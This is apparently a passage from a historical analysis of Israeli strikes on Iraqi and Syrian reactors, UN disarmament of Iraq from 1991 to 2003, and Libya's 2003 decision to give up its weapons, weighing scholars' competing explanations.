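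The larger disagreement is over what would have happened without the raid. Suppose that Iraq's secret programme, left alone, would have produced enough material for a bomb at the end of 1993, twelve years after it started. Whether the raid caused a long delay, an acceleration or something in between then depends on when Iraq would have had that material without the raid.

| What happens without the raid | Material for a first bomb | Effect of the raid |
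|---|---|---|
| Osirak makes 8 kg a year and nobody notices | End of 1982 | Delays it by 11 years |
| Osirak makes 1 kg a year and nobody notices | End of 1989 | Delays it by 4 years |
| Inspectors prevent cheating, and Iraq starts secret enrichment in 1985 | End of 1997 | Brings it forward by 4 years |
| Inspectors prevent cheating, and Iraq never starts a secret programme | Never | Creates the programme |

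In the first two rows, Iraq would have had to cheat for at least a year while French staff were watching, which most of the specialists Reiter cites thought very unlikely. In the last row, Saddam would have had to stay content with a reactor that could not give him a bomb. The third row seems the most plausible, although its date of 1985 is only an assumption. Reiter concedes that successful inspections might eventually have driven Iraq to work in secret, but he thinks the raid made it do so sooner. The war with Iran from 1980 to 1988 might also have led Iraq to begin secret work early, or left it too poor to begin at all.

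Fissile material alone would not have given Saddam a weapon for the Gulf War. In 1991 Iraqi scientists had not fully worked out the explosive lenses that compress the core, the initiator that starts the chain reaction, or a bomb design small enough to deliver. Reiter argues that a smaller programme would probably not have solved these problems faster. This weakens Pollack's claim, though Iraq might have worked harder on design if it had already had the plutonium.

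Pollack's argument also relies on an event nobody could have predicted in 1981. Saddam invaded Kuwait before his enrichment plants were ready, and an American-led coalition attacked them. If he had waited five years, he might have had two bombs by Albright's estimate, and the 1981 raid would now look like a disastrous mistake. Even the bombing of 1991 missed large parts of the programme. If the raid contributed to Iraq's disarmament, it did so only because a much larger war followed.

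### What Saddam wanted

Records captured after the 2003 invasion show that Saddam was interested in the bomb before the raid. They include millions of documents, from routine letters to recordings of his meetings with advisers (Foreign Policy Research Institute, *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?*, 2011). Brands and Palkki (2011), in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, used them to argue that his main aims were offensive. He hoped an Iraqi bomb would deter Israel from using its own, so that Arab armies could fight a long and bloody conventional war against Israel. In private meetings between 1978 and 1981, he repeatedly spoke of needing nuclear weapons to confront Israel.

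Begin's fear was therefore better founded than the reactor alone would suggest. These records make it hard to believe that the raid created Saddam's desire for a bomb. They do not contradict Braut-Hegghammer, because a dictator can want a bomb for years without organising anyone to build it. The raid probably gave the project urgency and a competent director, and it freed the project from French supervision. It also gave Saddam a defensive reason to want a bomb, in addition to his offensive ones. Soon after the attack he called on other governments to help the Arabs acquire nuclear weapons, which the CIA thought made Western suppliers warier of selling to him.

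The raid may also have confirmed what Saddam already believed about Israel. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's summary of a captured recording from October 1981, *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Senior Advisors Following the Israeli Attack* (1981), he explained why he had expected the strike and why he was pursuing nuclear weapons. A leader who expects an attack has less reason to change his mind when it comes. But Saddam was speaking four months after an embarrassing defeat, and may have claimed more foresight than he had.

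### Al-Kibar

On the night of 5–6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large square building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. Syria complained that Israeli planes had entered its airspace and dropped munitions, but did not admit to losing anything of value. Israel did not officially acknowledge the raid until March 2018. Israeli planners had hoped that silence would let President Bashar al-Assad avoid retaliating, and he did not retaliate.

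In April 2008 American intelligence officials published photographs taken inside the building before the strike. They showed a nearly finished reactor that closely resembled the one at Yongbyon, where North Korea made the plutonium for its bombs. The Syrian reactor was graphite-moderated and gas-cooled, like the one France had refused to sell Iraq, and would have run on natural uranium. Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, said that within a year of reaching full operation it could have produced enough plutonium for one or two weapons. The officials were highly confident that the building was a reactor built with North Korean help. They had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found no plant to separate the plutonium and no sign of work on a bomb. But the reactor was so badly suited to generating electricity or doing research that it had few plausible uses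 outside a weapons programme.

The IAEA had known nothing of the reactor and never saw it intact. Syria cleared away the ruins within weeks of the raid, then put up a new building on the site. When inspectors visited in June 2008, their samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium, which Syria had not declared there. Syria said the particles came from Israeli munitions, which the agency considered unlikely. Syria also refused to let the inspectors return or visit three other places that might have been connected with the site.

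In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. The following month its governing board found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action. In September 2025, after Assad's fall, the agency reported processed natural uranium in samples from one of three other sites. This finding suggests the project involved more than one building, but it is not evidence that work continued after 2007.

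### Why Syria did not rebuild

The early stage of Syria's programme is part of the explanation. Braut-Hegghammer expects a state with little nuclear infrastructure to find rebuilding too expensive and to struggle to find willing suppliers. But Iraq's programme was also at an early stage in 1981, and Iraq carried on. Unlike Syria, it had experienced physicists of its own, oil revenue and several foreign suppliers. During the 1980s it bought German centrifuge technology, a German X-ray machine, a Japanese high-speed camera and a Yugoslav-built plant for electromagnetic separation.

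Syria depended on North Korea for the design of its reactor at al-Kibar and much of the expertise to build it. Ramberg takes the strike on al-Kibar as evidence that force can end nuclear ambitions where the target lacks the scientific capacity to rebuild. For a second reactor, Syria would have needed North Korea to repeat a sale that American intelligence had just exposed, and satellite analysts would have been looking for the new site. Iraq could replace its lost reactor with a different technology, but Syria had no comparable alternative.

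The effects of secrecy are harder to judge. Assad had never admitted to having a reactor, so he did not have to replace it to save face. He also could not rebuild openly, or complain about the loss as Saddam had after Osirak, without admitting that the reactor had existed. The raid on Osirak had freed Iraq's programme from outside supervision, but the strike on Syria did not have this effect because secrecy had kept inspectors out from the start. Both sides kept quiet after the strike in Syria and neither did after the one in Iraq, but with only two cases nobody can separate the effect of secrecy from that of the other differences.

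Syria had gone more than three years without any known attempt to rebuild when civil war began in 2011, so the war explains less of the lack of rebuilding than it may seem to. After that, the war alone would have made a new programme very difficult. The government lost control of much of the east, and Islamic State held the area around al-Kibar for several years from 2014. Defenders of the strike often ask what would have happened if the group had captured a working reactor. This benefit, like the one in Pollack's argument about Kuwait, comes from an event that the attackers did not foresee.

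### Delay, resolve and further force

In Syria the strike destroyed an uninspected reactor that was well suited to making plutonium and close to starting up. The delay has lasted nineteen years so far, but how much of it the strike caused depends on when, if ever, Syria would have had a plant to separate the plutonium. Iraq's Osirak reactor was a poor source of plutonium and was under inspection, so destroying it probably caused a much shorter delay, and may have caused none. The CIA thought France could have rebuilt Osirak in one to three years, so much of the reactor's long absence was due to France's refusal to do so.

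The evidence from Iraq suggests that the raid strengthened Saddam's resolve. He had wanted a bomb before it, but afterwards he committed people and money to building one. In Syria, it is reasonably clear that Assad lacked the means to build a weapon after the strike, but not whether he still wanted one.

Israel never had to bomb a second reactor in either country, so both strikes appear successful if the test is whether further force was needed. In Iraq, however, other states had to end the weapons programme through a war and years of inspection. Iraq and Israel exchanged no attacks for almost ten years after 1981, which would have looked like a restored balance to anyone unaware that Iraq was secretly preparing the shift in power that Israel had bombed it to prevent.

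The Iraqi evidence is unusually rich, but much of it comes from people with something to gain. Scientists who wrote memoirs after 2003 had reason to present their work before 1981 as innocent, and Khadduri dates the entire weapons programme from the raid. Hamza, whose more alarming account had influential supporters in Washington, had reason to do the opposite. The captured recordings were not meant for the public, but Saddam liked to impress his advisers, and they were afraid of him. Declassified American papers, many with whole pages blacked out, are better evidence of what Washington believed than of what Iraq was doing, as the CIA's 1983 assessment shows. Scholars have no comparable records from Assad's government. Since nobody has found a second reactor, they infer that he gave up after 2007.

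## Sanctions, inspections and air strikes in Iraq, 1991–2003

The secret programme that Iraq built up after the Osirak raid was still unfinished in February 1991, when an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. The coalition stopped well short of Baghdad and left Saddam Hussein in power. For the next twelve years other governments tried to keep him disarmed with sanctions, inspectors and air strikes. It was the most thorough attempt to disarm a state without occupying it since the Allies inspected Germany in the 1920s.

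Historians know far more about the target's view in this case, because they have captured recordings of Saddam's meetings. The political scientist Reid Pauly uses them in *Sanctions with Inspectors* (2025) to trace what Iraq's leaders expected to gain by complying.

### What Resolution 687 demanded

On 3 April 1991, the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in *Resolution 687* (1991), which required Iraq to give up all its chemical and biological weapons and the laboratories and factories used to develop and make them. Iraq also had to give up every ballistic missile with a range of more than 150 kilometres, which left it with battlefield rockets but no missiles that could reach Israel. It could not have nuclear weapons, material usable in them, or any facility for developing them.

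The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) checked Iraq's compliance on chemical and biological weapons and missiles, while the IAEA's Iraq Action Team covered the nuclear programme. Iraq had to declare everything it had, and UNSCOM could also inspect undeclared sites. The resolution described Iraq's disarmament as a step towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, a zone that still does not exist. The Treaty of Versailles had similarly presented German disarmament as a step towards disarmament by all countries.

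The timetable was very short. Iraq had 15 days to make its declaration. UN officials had 45 days to draw up a plan for the handover of chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and Iraq had to complete the handover within 45 days of the Council approving the plan. If the Council had approved it at once, the deadline would have fallen in early July.

The Council had cut off almost all of Iraq's trade in August 1990, and it now made part of that trade conditional on disarmament. Under paragraph 22, the ban on buying Iraqi goods, which in practice meant oil, would lapse once the Council had approved a scheme for compensating the victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had disarmed. The ban on selling goods to Iraq exempted medicine, food and essential civilian supplies, and the Council was to review the rest every 60 days in light of Iraq's "policies and practices" in general, not only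 its disarmament. The arms embargo had no end date.

The link between disarmament and sanctions relief was a positive incentive, as the Arms Control Association describes it, but a weak one. Disarmament by itself entitled Iraq only to sell its oil, and even that required the agreement of the Security Council, where the United States had a veto.

### What the bombing missed

American aircraft destroyed Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha in 1991, and Pauly credits the war with setting back a programme that was about to enrich uranium on a larger scale. But the planners had not known how large the programme was. That summer, according to Braut-Hegghammer's lecture *Cheaters Dilemma* (2023), inspectors photographed a convoy of 85 lorries leaving a military base with heavy equipment that had no use outside a nuclear weapons programme.

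Inspectors later found sites that the bombing had missed or only partly destroyed. At Al-Atheer, where Iraq had worked on the design of the bomb, inspectors told the Iraqis either to give a better account of the site or to let them demolish its eight buildings. Saddam chose demolition over admitting that he had meant to build a weapon. Iraq admitted that it had planned a centrifuge plant at Al-Furat after inspectors produced evidence of it. To hide the purpose of the centrifuge laboratory at Rashdiya, Iraqi workers stripped the building to its frame, removed the topsoil and built an exact replica with no detectable trace of enriched uranium.

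After the war, Iraq also still had thousands of chemical weapons and some biological ones. It secretly destroyed many of these itself, so there is no reliable total for what survived the bombing. For the same reason, any count of what inspectors destroyed understates how much Iraq disarmed after the war.

Saddam still wanted to continue the nuclear programme after the bombing. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the centrifuge work, recalled that Saddam ordered it to resume immediately after the ceasefire and that staff brought equipment out of hiding. According to Pauly, Saddam dropped the plan because Resolution 687 threatened renewed war if he went on. Six weeks of air strikes had wrecked much of the programme, but Iraq was kept from rebuilding it by a threat tied to a specific demand, with inspectors in the country to check that it complied.

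### Secret destruction, 1991–93

Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, ran the weapons programmes and decided how Iraq would answer the resolution. In Braut-Hegghammer's account, the senior scientists advised him to confess everything, because nobody could hide programmes with thousands of employees and enormous buildings. Kamil instead ordered them to declare only what outsiders already knew. Iraqi intelligence officers thought the inspections would last a few months, and complained that even this was too long to keep up the pretence.

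Iraq's pretence barely lasted until summer. After inspectors photographed the lorries, Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, flew to Baghdad and offered Iraqi officials a way to save face by suggesting that they might have misread the resolution. They insisted that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme, but a few days later Iraq admitted that it had one.

In the summer of 1991 Iraqi units burned, blew up or buried most of the weapons that Iraq had not declared. They did not tell the inspectors, and they destroyed many of the records too. Iraqi officials later explained that they had expected an attack if they admitted to having more weapons.

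Iraq's decision to destroy weapons in secret disarmed the country but also removed the proof that it had disarmed. UNSCOM worked by material accounting, comparing what Iraq had bought, made and fired with what remained. Suppose Iraq had made 1,000 bombs, fired 300, and could show inspectors the wreckage of 500. The other 200 might be destroyed and buried in an unmarked pit, or intact in a warehouse, and searching could not prove that no such warehouse existed. Braut-Hegghammer traces most of Iraq's later difficulties to this decision.

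Iraq's leaders expected sanctions to end soon. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) considers this reasonable, since earlier IAEA inspectors had made a few visits, found nothing wrong and left. But by August 1991 Saddam was complaining to his advisers that he had given up his missiles and his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and had not received "even a piece of bread" in return. Pauly cites this as an early sign that Saddam doubted compliance would ever be rewarded. The complaint is also strange, because Saddam was still hiding much of what he had destroyed, and nobody could reward him for disarmament they did not know about.

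In October 1991 the Council passed Resolution 715, which required Iraq to accept permanent monitoring. Iraq refused for two years. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, Iraqi leaders assumed that sanctions would last as long as the inspectors stayed. They accepted monitoring in November 1993, hoping that the Council would then lift sanctions immediately, but it did not. Resolution 715 also required Iraq to pass a law against future work on banned weapons, which it did only in February 2003.

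In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was hiding things mainly to keep its options open, and much less because it feared admitting what it had already done. Braut-Hegghammer thinks this was a sensible reading of that summer's events but finds that the agency never seriously revisited it. In 1992 UN inspectors privately told Washington and London that Iraq's weapons no longer threatened the region and that most of the remaining work was accounting.

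### A false crisis and a defector, 1994–95

When an UNSCOM report in September 1994 brought no relief from sanctions, Saddam moved divisions of the Republican Guard, his best troops, towards Kuwait. In a recorded meeting that October, he told his advisers that the move was meant to get sanctions lifted. He hoped to exploit a split in the Security Council, where France and Russia wanted to lift sanctions in stages as Iraq complied, while the United States and Britain wanted complete disarmament first. The American army went on alert, the Council held together, and Saddam withdrew his troops without gaining any concessions.

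By early 1995 Saddam's inner circle was openly sceptical. When inspectors asked about missiles again, Saddam complained that they had never really closed the file. Tariq Aziz, his deputy prime minister, predicted that once the Americans ran out of technical and legal objections, they would find political reasons to keep sanctions in place. Aziz nevertheless argued in May for one more admission. UNSCOM had strong evidence that Iraq had made biological weapons, and he said that confessing would help France and Russia argue Iraq's case. Kamil replied that Iraq had concealed the biological programme inside its chemical declarations, so a confession would reopen everything. In July they compromised by admitting to the inspectors that Iraq had produced large quantities of biological agents but claiming, implausibly, that it had never put them into weapons.

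On 7 August 1995 Kamil quarrelled with other members of the ruling family and fled to Jordan. He told UN inspectors and American intelligence officers that Iraq had filled missile warheads with biological agents, had tried to build a nuclear weapon in a hurry after invading Kuwait, and had run an illegal purchasing network in Europe. Within a week Iraqi security officials had listed everything he knew, and Iraq then disclosed all of it. Officials packed documents, computer disks and centrifuge parts into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on a farm Kamil owned, and on 18 August hinted to the inspectors that they should look there.

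After the 2003 invasion, the CIA concluded that Iraq's disclosures following the defection had been a genuine attempt to come clean, and that major concealment had ended in 1995. At the time, though, analysts in Washington grew more suspicious, because they learned that Iraq had made more biological weapons than they had suspected and concluded that it confessed only when caught. Years later, as vice-president, Dick Cheney cited the episode as a reminder that defectors often revealed more than inspectors did. Pauly considers this a misreading, because Iraq followed up the defection with real disclosures. But four years of inspections had missed filled biological warheads, so analysts had good reason to trust the next clean report less.

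### The palaces and Desert Fox, 1996–98

UNSCOM responded to Kamil's revelations by investigating how Iraq had hidden so much for so long. This led its inspectors to military bases, to Saddam's palaces and to the agencies that guarded him. Iraqi leaders took the investigation as proof that the inspections were a cover for removing him. Saddam told his advisers more than once that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

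American officials said much the same in public. Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, said in March 1997 that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons, and that it looked forward to a successor government. In October 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made it American policy to overthrow Saddam. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who had led UNSCOM until 1997, later said that his strategy could work only if Iraq believed sanctions would end once it had disarmed, and that American leaders could not risk lifting them.

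Iraq stopped cooperating with UN inspectors on 5 August 1998. Under threat of American and British bombing, it promised in November to resume, then broke the promise. Pauly writes that Saddam kicked the inspectors out, while the Arms Control Association states that the UN withdrew them in December, shortly before the bombing. The accounts are compatible, since the UN withdrew the inspectors after Saddam had made their work impossible. About a week earlier, Saddam had told his advisers that Iraq had no banned weapons left, "not even one screw". He expected to be bombed but thought a full invasion unlikely.

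In Operation Desert Fox, American and British forces attacked suspected weapons sites for four days. Iraq had already suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes, so the strikes had very little to delay. They also failed to restore inspections, which did not resume for almost four years. Obeidi thought the strikes were meant to force Iraq to cooperate but had the opposite effect.

Iraq did not rebuild its weapons programmes after the inspectors left. According to Braut-Hegghammer, scientists proposed new weapons projects, including biological ones, but their superiors rejected them because the work would violate UN resolutions and might bring punishment. Saddam and other senior officials repeatedly asked for confirmation that no programme was running. She thinks they asked because they could not fully control their scientists, though she acknowledges that a leader hoping for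 a different answer could have asked the same question. The threat of punishment therefore seems to have kept deterring Iraq, but no foreign government could see that it had.

### The return of the inspectors, 2002–03

In November 2002 the Security Council passed Resolution 1441, which offered Iraq a final opportunity to comply. Saddam readmitted the inspectors, who now worked for a new body, UNMOVIC, led by Blix. He ordered officials to let them in even without Iraqi escorts. Blix later described an almost frantic Iraqi effort to find evidence and people for the inspectors to interview. The inspectors found no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but they did find missiles that could fly about 30 kilometres beyond the limit, and Iraq began to destroy them.

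Iraq still acted in ways that made it look guilty. Its new declaration ran to thousands of pages, but officials left out some historical details they had declared before, because they feared that any mention of equipment with both civilian and military uses would serve as a pretext for war. Guards had orders never to mention nerve gas. Iraq had none, and the order was meant to prevent misunderstandings, but to outsiders it looked like an attempt to hide something. Early in 2002 the government had considered printing its old declarations in newspapers to answer American and British accusations. The files record many objections, such as that publication would expose former suppliers and reveal details of Iraq's missiles, but Braut-Hegghammer found no official who objected that it would expose a current programme.

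Orders also failed to reach lower-level officials or had no effect on them. The head of Iraq's monitoring directorate spent hours pleading with his staff to cooperate and warning them that the alternative was war. Some officials had hidden documents and centrifuge designs in their gardens, either to sell or to keep until the government fell. Several of Saddam's ministers did not believe him when he told them Iraq had no banned weapons.

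By February 2003 few Iraqi officials thought anything they did would matter. At a dinner in Baghdad one of them told Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix at the IAEA, that the war was "a done deal". Iraq still offered methods for settling the remaining questions about what it had destroyed in 1991, and Blix thought some of these methods could have worked within months.

### What the search after the invasion found

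The Iraq Survey Group searched Iraq for more than a year, first under David Kay and then under Charles Duelfer. Kay told the US Senate in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong", as the former inspector Robert Kelley recalls in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*. According to Coe and Vaynman, Duelfer's final report found that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction in 2003 and had suspended its programmes by 1996. It also found that Iraq had kept the people needed to restart them, and that Saddam meant to do so once sanctions ended.

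Other accounts put the end earlier. *Cheater's Dilemma*, a Belfer Center notice for a seminar by Braut-Hegghammer, states that Iraq destroyed its weapons in the summer of 1991 and disbanded the programmes soon afterwards. The dates may differ because weapons are easier to get rid of than the plants and teams that make them.

The finding about Saddam's intentions is less certain than the finding about his weapons. The report's chapter on intent, the CIA's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), calls his intent "veiled", and investigators had to reconstruct it largely from what he and his subordinates said. The refusals of new projects after 1998 are consistent with either a loss of interest in the weapons or a decision to wait until sanctions ended.

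Investigators also concluded that Saddam had kept up doubts about his weapons to frighten Iran. *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, in War on the Rocks, traces part of this idea to George Piro, the FBI agent who questioned Saddam for weeks until Saddam mentioned that he feared an Iranian invasion. Pauly finds no new evidence for the idea in the recordings. Braut-Hegghammer points out that UN inspectors had suggested the same explanation in 1992 and that some of the same people took part in the later investigation, so its conclusion was not independent of the inspectors' suggestion.

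### Why Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed

Pauly blames the assurance dilemma. In his view, Iraq's leaders took American threats seriously throughout and wanted sanctions lifted, but they gradually concluded that punishment would continue whatever they did. He thinks the United States never made clear that relief would follow compliance, so tougher threats would not have helped.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) puts more weight on Iraq's earlier lies. Each new confession showed that the previous declaration had been false and made sanctions relief less likely, but continued denial also kept sanctions in place. Officials made this worse when they disobeyed orders or feared that disclosing too much would anger Saddam. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq resisted inspection because inspectors might help the United States overthrow Saddam. The CIA had placed agents in inspection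 teams and reportedly used visits to contact people plotting a coup. The Special Security Organization both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning about his security.

The explanations overlap, but some events fit one of them much better than the others. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

| Event | Assurance dilemma | Cheater's dilemma | Fear of overthrow |
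|---|---|---|---|
| Secret destruction of weapons, 1991 | Partial fit | Good fit | Weak fit |
| Disclosures after Kamil's defection, 1995 | Partial fit | Good fit | Weak fit |
| Obstruction at palaces and security offices, 1996–98 | Partial fit | Weak fit | Good fit |
| End of cooperation, August 1998 | Good fit | Partial fit | Good fit |
| Return of inspectors, November 2002 | Poor fit | Weak fit | Poor fit |
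| Officials ignoring orders to cooperate, 2003 | Weak fit | Good fit | Weak fit |

Kamil's defection comes closest to an experiment, because it suddenly changed what outsiders knew and left most other things as they were. A few weeks earlier, Saddam had been threatening to end cooperation. His hopes of sanctions relief had not improved by mid-August, but he disclosed everything that Kamil might have revealed. Pauly explains this by arguing that a target will admit what its opponents already know, since the admission can do no further harm. This is sensible, but it is close to what American officials meant when they accused Iraq of "cheat and retreat". The two sides described the same conduct but disagreed about whether Iraq was still hiding anything.

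Coe and Vaynman's best evidence is where Iraq obstructed inspections. Drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, they report that almost all the obstructed visits were to places connected with Saddam's security, and recordings show his advisers discussing the danger that inspections posed to it. Their further claim, that without this danger Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections and the war would not have happened, is hard to accept. Better access in 1997 could not have recovered the records that Iraq destroyed in 1991, and Albright had already said that sanctions would outlast compliance. Coe and Vaynman also cite the Iraq Survey Group as proof that inspectors could have settled the question at modest cost, but the group worked in an occupied country whose security services no longer existed.

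Pauly concedes that his theory fails in November 2002. Iraq had less reason than ever to expect relief, yet it let the inspectors back in. The obvious difference was the army gathering on its borders. The Foreign Service Journal argues that in the 1990s blocking inspectors for an hour or two had brought Saddam only more sanctions and very limited strikes, which he could tolerate. His behaviour supports this, because he yielded in 1991 and 2002, when he faced a large war, but not in 1998, when he expected only bombing. The severity of the threat therefore seems to matter more than Pauly allows, although even a threat of invasion could not make Iraq produce records it no longer had.

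A deeper disagreement is about which side could not make a credible promise. Some scholars hold that Saddam could not credibly promise to stay disarmed. Pauly argues instead that the United States could not credibly promise to stop punishing Iraq. Coe and Vaynman also place the main problem on the American side, but they focus on whether the United States could promise not to use what inspectors learned against Saddam. They accept that Iraq was strongly tempted to rebuild, and think that thorough enough monitoring could have reassured Washington. The two problems probably reinforced each other. The more certain Washington was that Saddam would rebuild when sanctions ended, the less it could offer to end them.

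### Whether containment was working

Containment succeeded if judged only by its effect on Iraq's weapons. MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003), published two months before the invasion, argued that inspections and long-term monitoring had kept Iraq's capabilities acceptably low. Brookings' *War Against Saddam's Regime*, congressional testimony from 2002, supported a final ultimatum but judged from the historical record that containment would protect American interests. Later events showed that both were right on the facts. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the first President Bush, said in 2003 that sanctions had also stopped Saddam from rebuilding his conventional army.

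Critics worried about how long sanctions and inspections could last. The CIA later assessed that other governments were losing the will to maintain them by the summer of 1995. Before the inspectors returned in 2002, the Washington Institute warned that if they found little and announced that disarmament was complete, governments would struggle to sustain support for the years of monitoring that were supposed to follow. This concern was fair, but it applies to any limit that depends on other countries' patience, and by itself it is as much an argument for better monitoring as for war.

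American policy caused some of the erosion. France and Russia could defend sanctions as a way to disarm Iraq, but only the United States on the Council had made regime change its official policy. When Washington announced that sanctions would stay until Saddam left, it was asking its partners to bear the costs of an aim they did not share.

Iraqi civilians suffered most of the harm from sanctions. Before 1990 Iraq had imported about 70 per cent of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals, and had paid for them with oil, which it could no longer freely sell. Pauly reports that Iraq's annual output fell from $180 billion in 1990 to less than half a billion in 1991. The lower figure would mean less than $30 a person a year, so it probably reflects the collapse of the currency more than the real fall in production, though that fall was undoubtedly enormous. In late 1991 Aziz told colleagues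 that the police, the courts and the rest of the state were falling apart.

The Oil-for-Food Programme, which the Council approved in April 1995, let Iraq sell up to $1 billion of oil every 90 days to buy food and medicine, or roughly 55 cents a day for each of its about 20 million people. Saddam turned it down at first and accepted only after the economy had reached its lowest point. He therefore shares responsibility for the suffering, from which he and his circle protected themselves, but that did not make the policy easier to defend. *The Gulf War's Afterlife* (2021) describes how successive American governments failed to find a way to contain Saddam and relieve ordinary Iraqis at the same time.

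Containment also required a permanent military effort. American and British aircraft patrolled no-fly zones over northern and southern Iraq, and the United States kept forces in the region that it could reinforce in a crisis, as it did in 1994. Larger threats were harder to keep up. The force assembled by the Pentagon had brought the inspectors back, but early in 2003 the Pentagon told the White House that these tens of thousands of troops could not stay ready through the summer heat, so they could not wait for the inspectors to finish.

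The invasion turned out to be far more expensive than containing Iraq. The Arms Control Association's *The Cost of Ignoring UN Inspectors* reports that the United States suffered 4,800 dead and 32,000 wounded and spent hundreds of billions of dollars, and that Iraq's losses were far greater. Powell argues that a state may fight to escape the endless cost of deterring an enemy. This describes the temptation to invade well, but it assumes that the state can estimate the cost of the war.

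In 2002 Ekéus and Jessica Mathews, who headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed a middle course in which a multinational force backed by the Security Council would accompany inspectors into Iraq (Responsible Statecraft, 2023). The Bush administration did not adopt the plan. Armed escorts might have made obstruction pointless, but they would also have increased Saddam's fear of a coup, and they could not have supplied the missing records.

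### From disarmament to regime change

The campaign had ended Iraq's weapons programmes by 1996 at the latest, but the United States still went to war over them in 2003, partly because its intelligence was wrong. American agencies had little direct evidence of new programmes in 1997, 1999 or 2002, but they assumed that Iraq was hiding them because it had done so before. A lack of evidence therefore could not reassure them.

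Historians still dispute why the United States invaded Iraq, and the answer affects how much the intelligence mattered. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into two schools. One holds that President George W. Bush acted mainly to protect the United States from Iraqi weapons and their possible transfer to terrorists. If so, more convincing proof of disarmament might have prevented the war. The other holds that he wanted to preserve and extend American dominance, in which case such proof would probably have changed only the public case for war.

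Bush's remarks support both. He told senators in March 2002 that he was "taking [Saddam] out", and in July his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, told a colleague that Bush had made up his mind. But in February he had suggested that Saddam might change if he thought the Americans would overthrow him, and as late as January 2003 he told Rice only that they would "probably" have to go to war. The historian Melvyn Leffler, whom Pauly cites, concludes that the administration never settled whether it was trying to eliminate weapons or remove a government.

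Saddam had in substance met the first of these demands, but he could not meet the second and remain in power. In March 2003 Bush gave him 48 hours to leave Iraq, though Bush had said privately that American forces would go in even if Saddam left.

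## Disarmament agreed under threat: Libya and Syria's chemical weapons

Nine months after American forces invaded Iraq, Muammar Qaddafi's government in Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Ten years later, Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria agreed to hand over its chemical weapons rather than face American air strikes. Neither deal required the leader to give up power. But NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Qaddafi in 2011, and since Assad fell in December 2024, inspectors have found chemical munitions that he never declared.

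### What Libya gave up

Libya announced on 19 December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain, that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. In January 2004 an American aircraft flew out about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment, including centrifuge parts, uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges spin) and drawings of a nuclear warhead. About a thousand tonnes more left by ship in March, along with five Scud-C missiles. Libya also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and declared roughly 25 tonnes of mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs. Bulldozers crushed more than 3,000 empty bombs designed to carry the gas.

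The nuclear programme was less advanced than this cargo suggests. Libya had bought most of the equipment from the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, and had ordered 10,000 centrifuges. It had assembled only small test groups of an older model and had not enriched any uranium. Qaddafi gave up less by handing over crates of parts than he would have by closing a working plant, and Libya had few engineers who could have restarted the programme. Libya's disarmament is therefore weak evidence of what pressure can achieve against a state that has mastered the technology.

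### Why Qaddafi agreed

The UN Security Council had imposed sanctions on Libya in 1992, after American and British prosecutors charged two Libyans with the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, which killed 270 people. The Council suspended the sanctions in 1999, when Qaddafi handed over the suspects, and lifted them in September 2003, after Libya agreed to pay compensation. By December, Qaddafi could no longer gain relief from UN sanctions by disarming, but he could still gain an end to separate American sanctions, which kept American oil companies and their technology out of Libya.

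The United States and Libya had also been talking directly for several years. Jentleson and Whytock recount in *Who “Won” Libya?* that the talks began in secret late in Bill Clinton's presidency and continued under George W. Bush, with Britain playing a significant part. Martin Indyk, who led the American side in 1999, later wrote that Libya had offered even then to give up its chemical weapons, but that Washington wanted to settle Lockerbie first. He used this to argue that the Iraq war had not forced Qaddafi to disarm. Yet Libya went on buying nuclear equipment after 1999 and obtained the warhead drawings around the end of 2001. Qaddafi may have wanted something to bargain with, or he may equally not yet have decided to disarm.

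Libyan envoys approached British intelligence in March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq. In 2004 Vice-President Dick Cheney credited the war with Libya's decision to disarm, and pointed out that Libya announced it within a week of Saddam Hussein's capture. The capture can't have made much difference, because American and British experts had already visited Libya's weapons sites twice by then. The invasion itself is harder to dismiss as a cause, because Qaddafi reportedly told Silvio Berlusconi, the Italian prime minister, that he would do what the Americans wanted after seeing what happened in Iraq.

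In October 2003 the United States and its partners diverted a ship, the *BBC China*, to an Italian port and found thousands of centrifuge parts on their way to Libya. The discovery probably helps to explain why Qaddafi let in the first team of experts about two weeks later, since denying the nuclear programme had become pointless. Saddam had reacted in much the same way when his son-in-law defected in 1995. But the discovery cannot explain why Qaddafi opened the talks, because he had done so seven months earlier.

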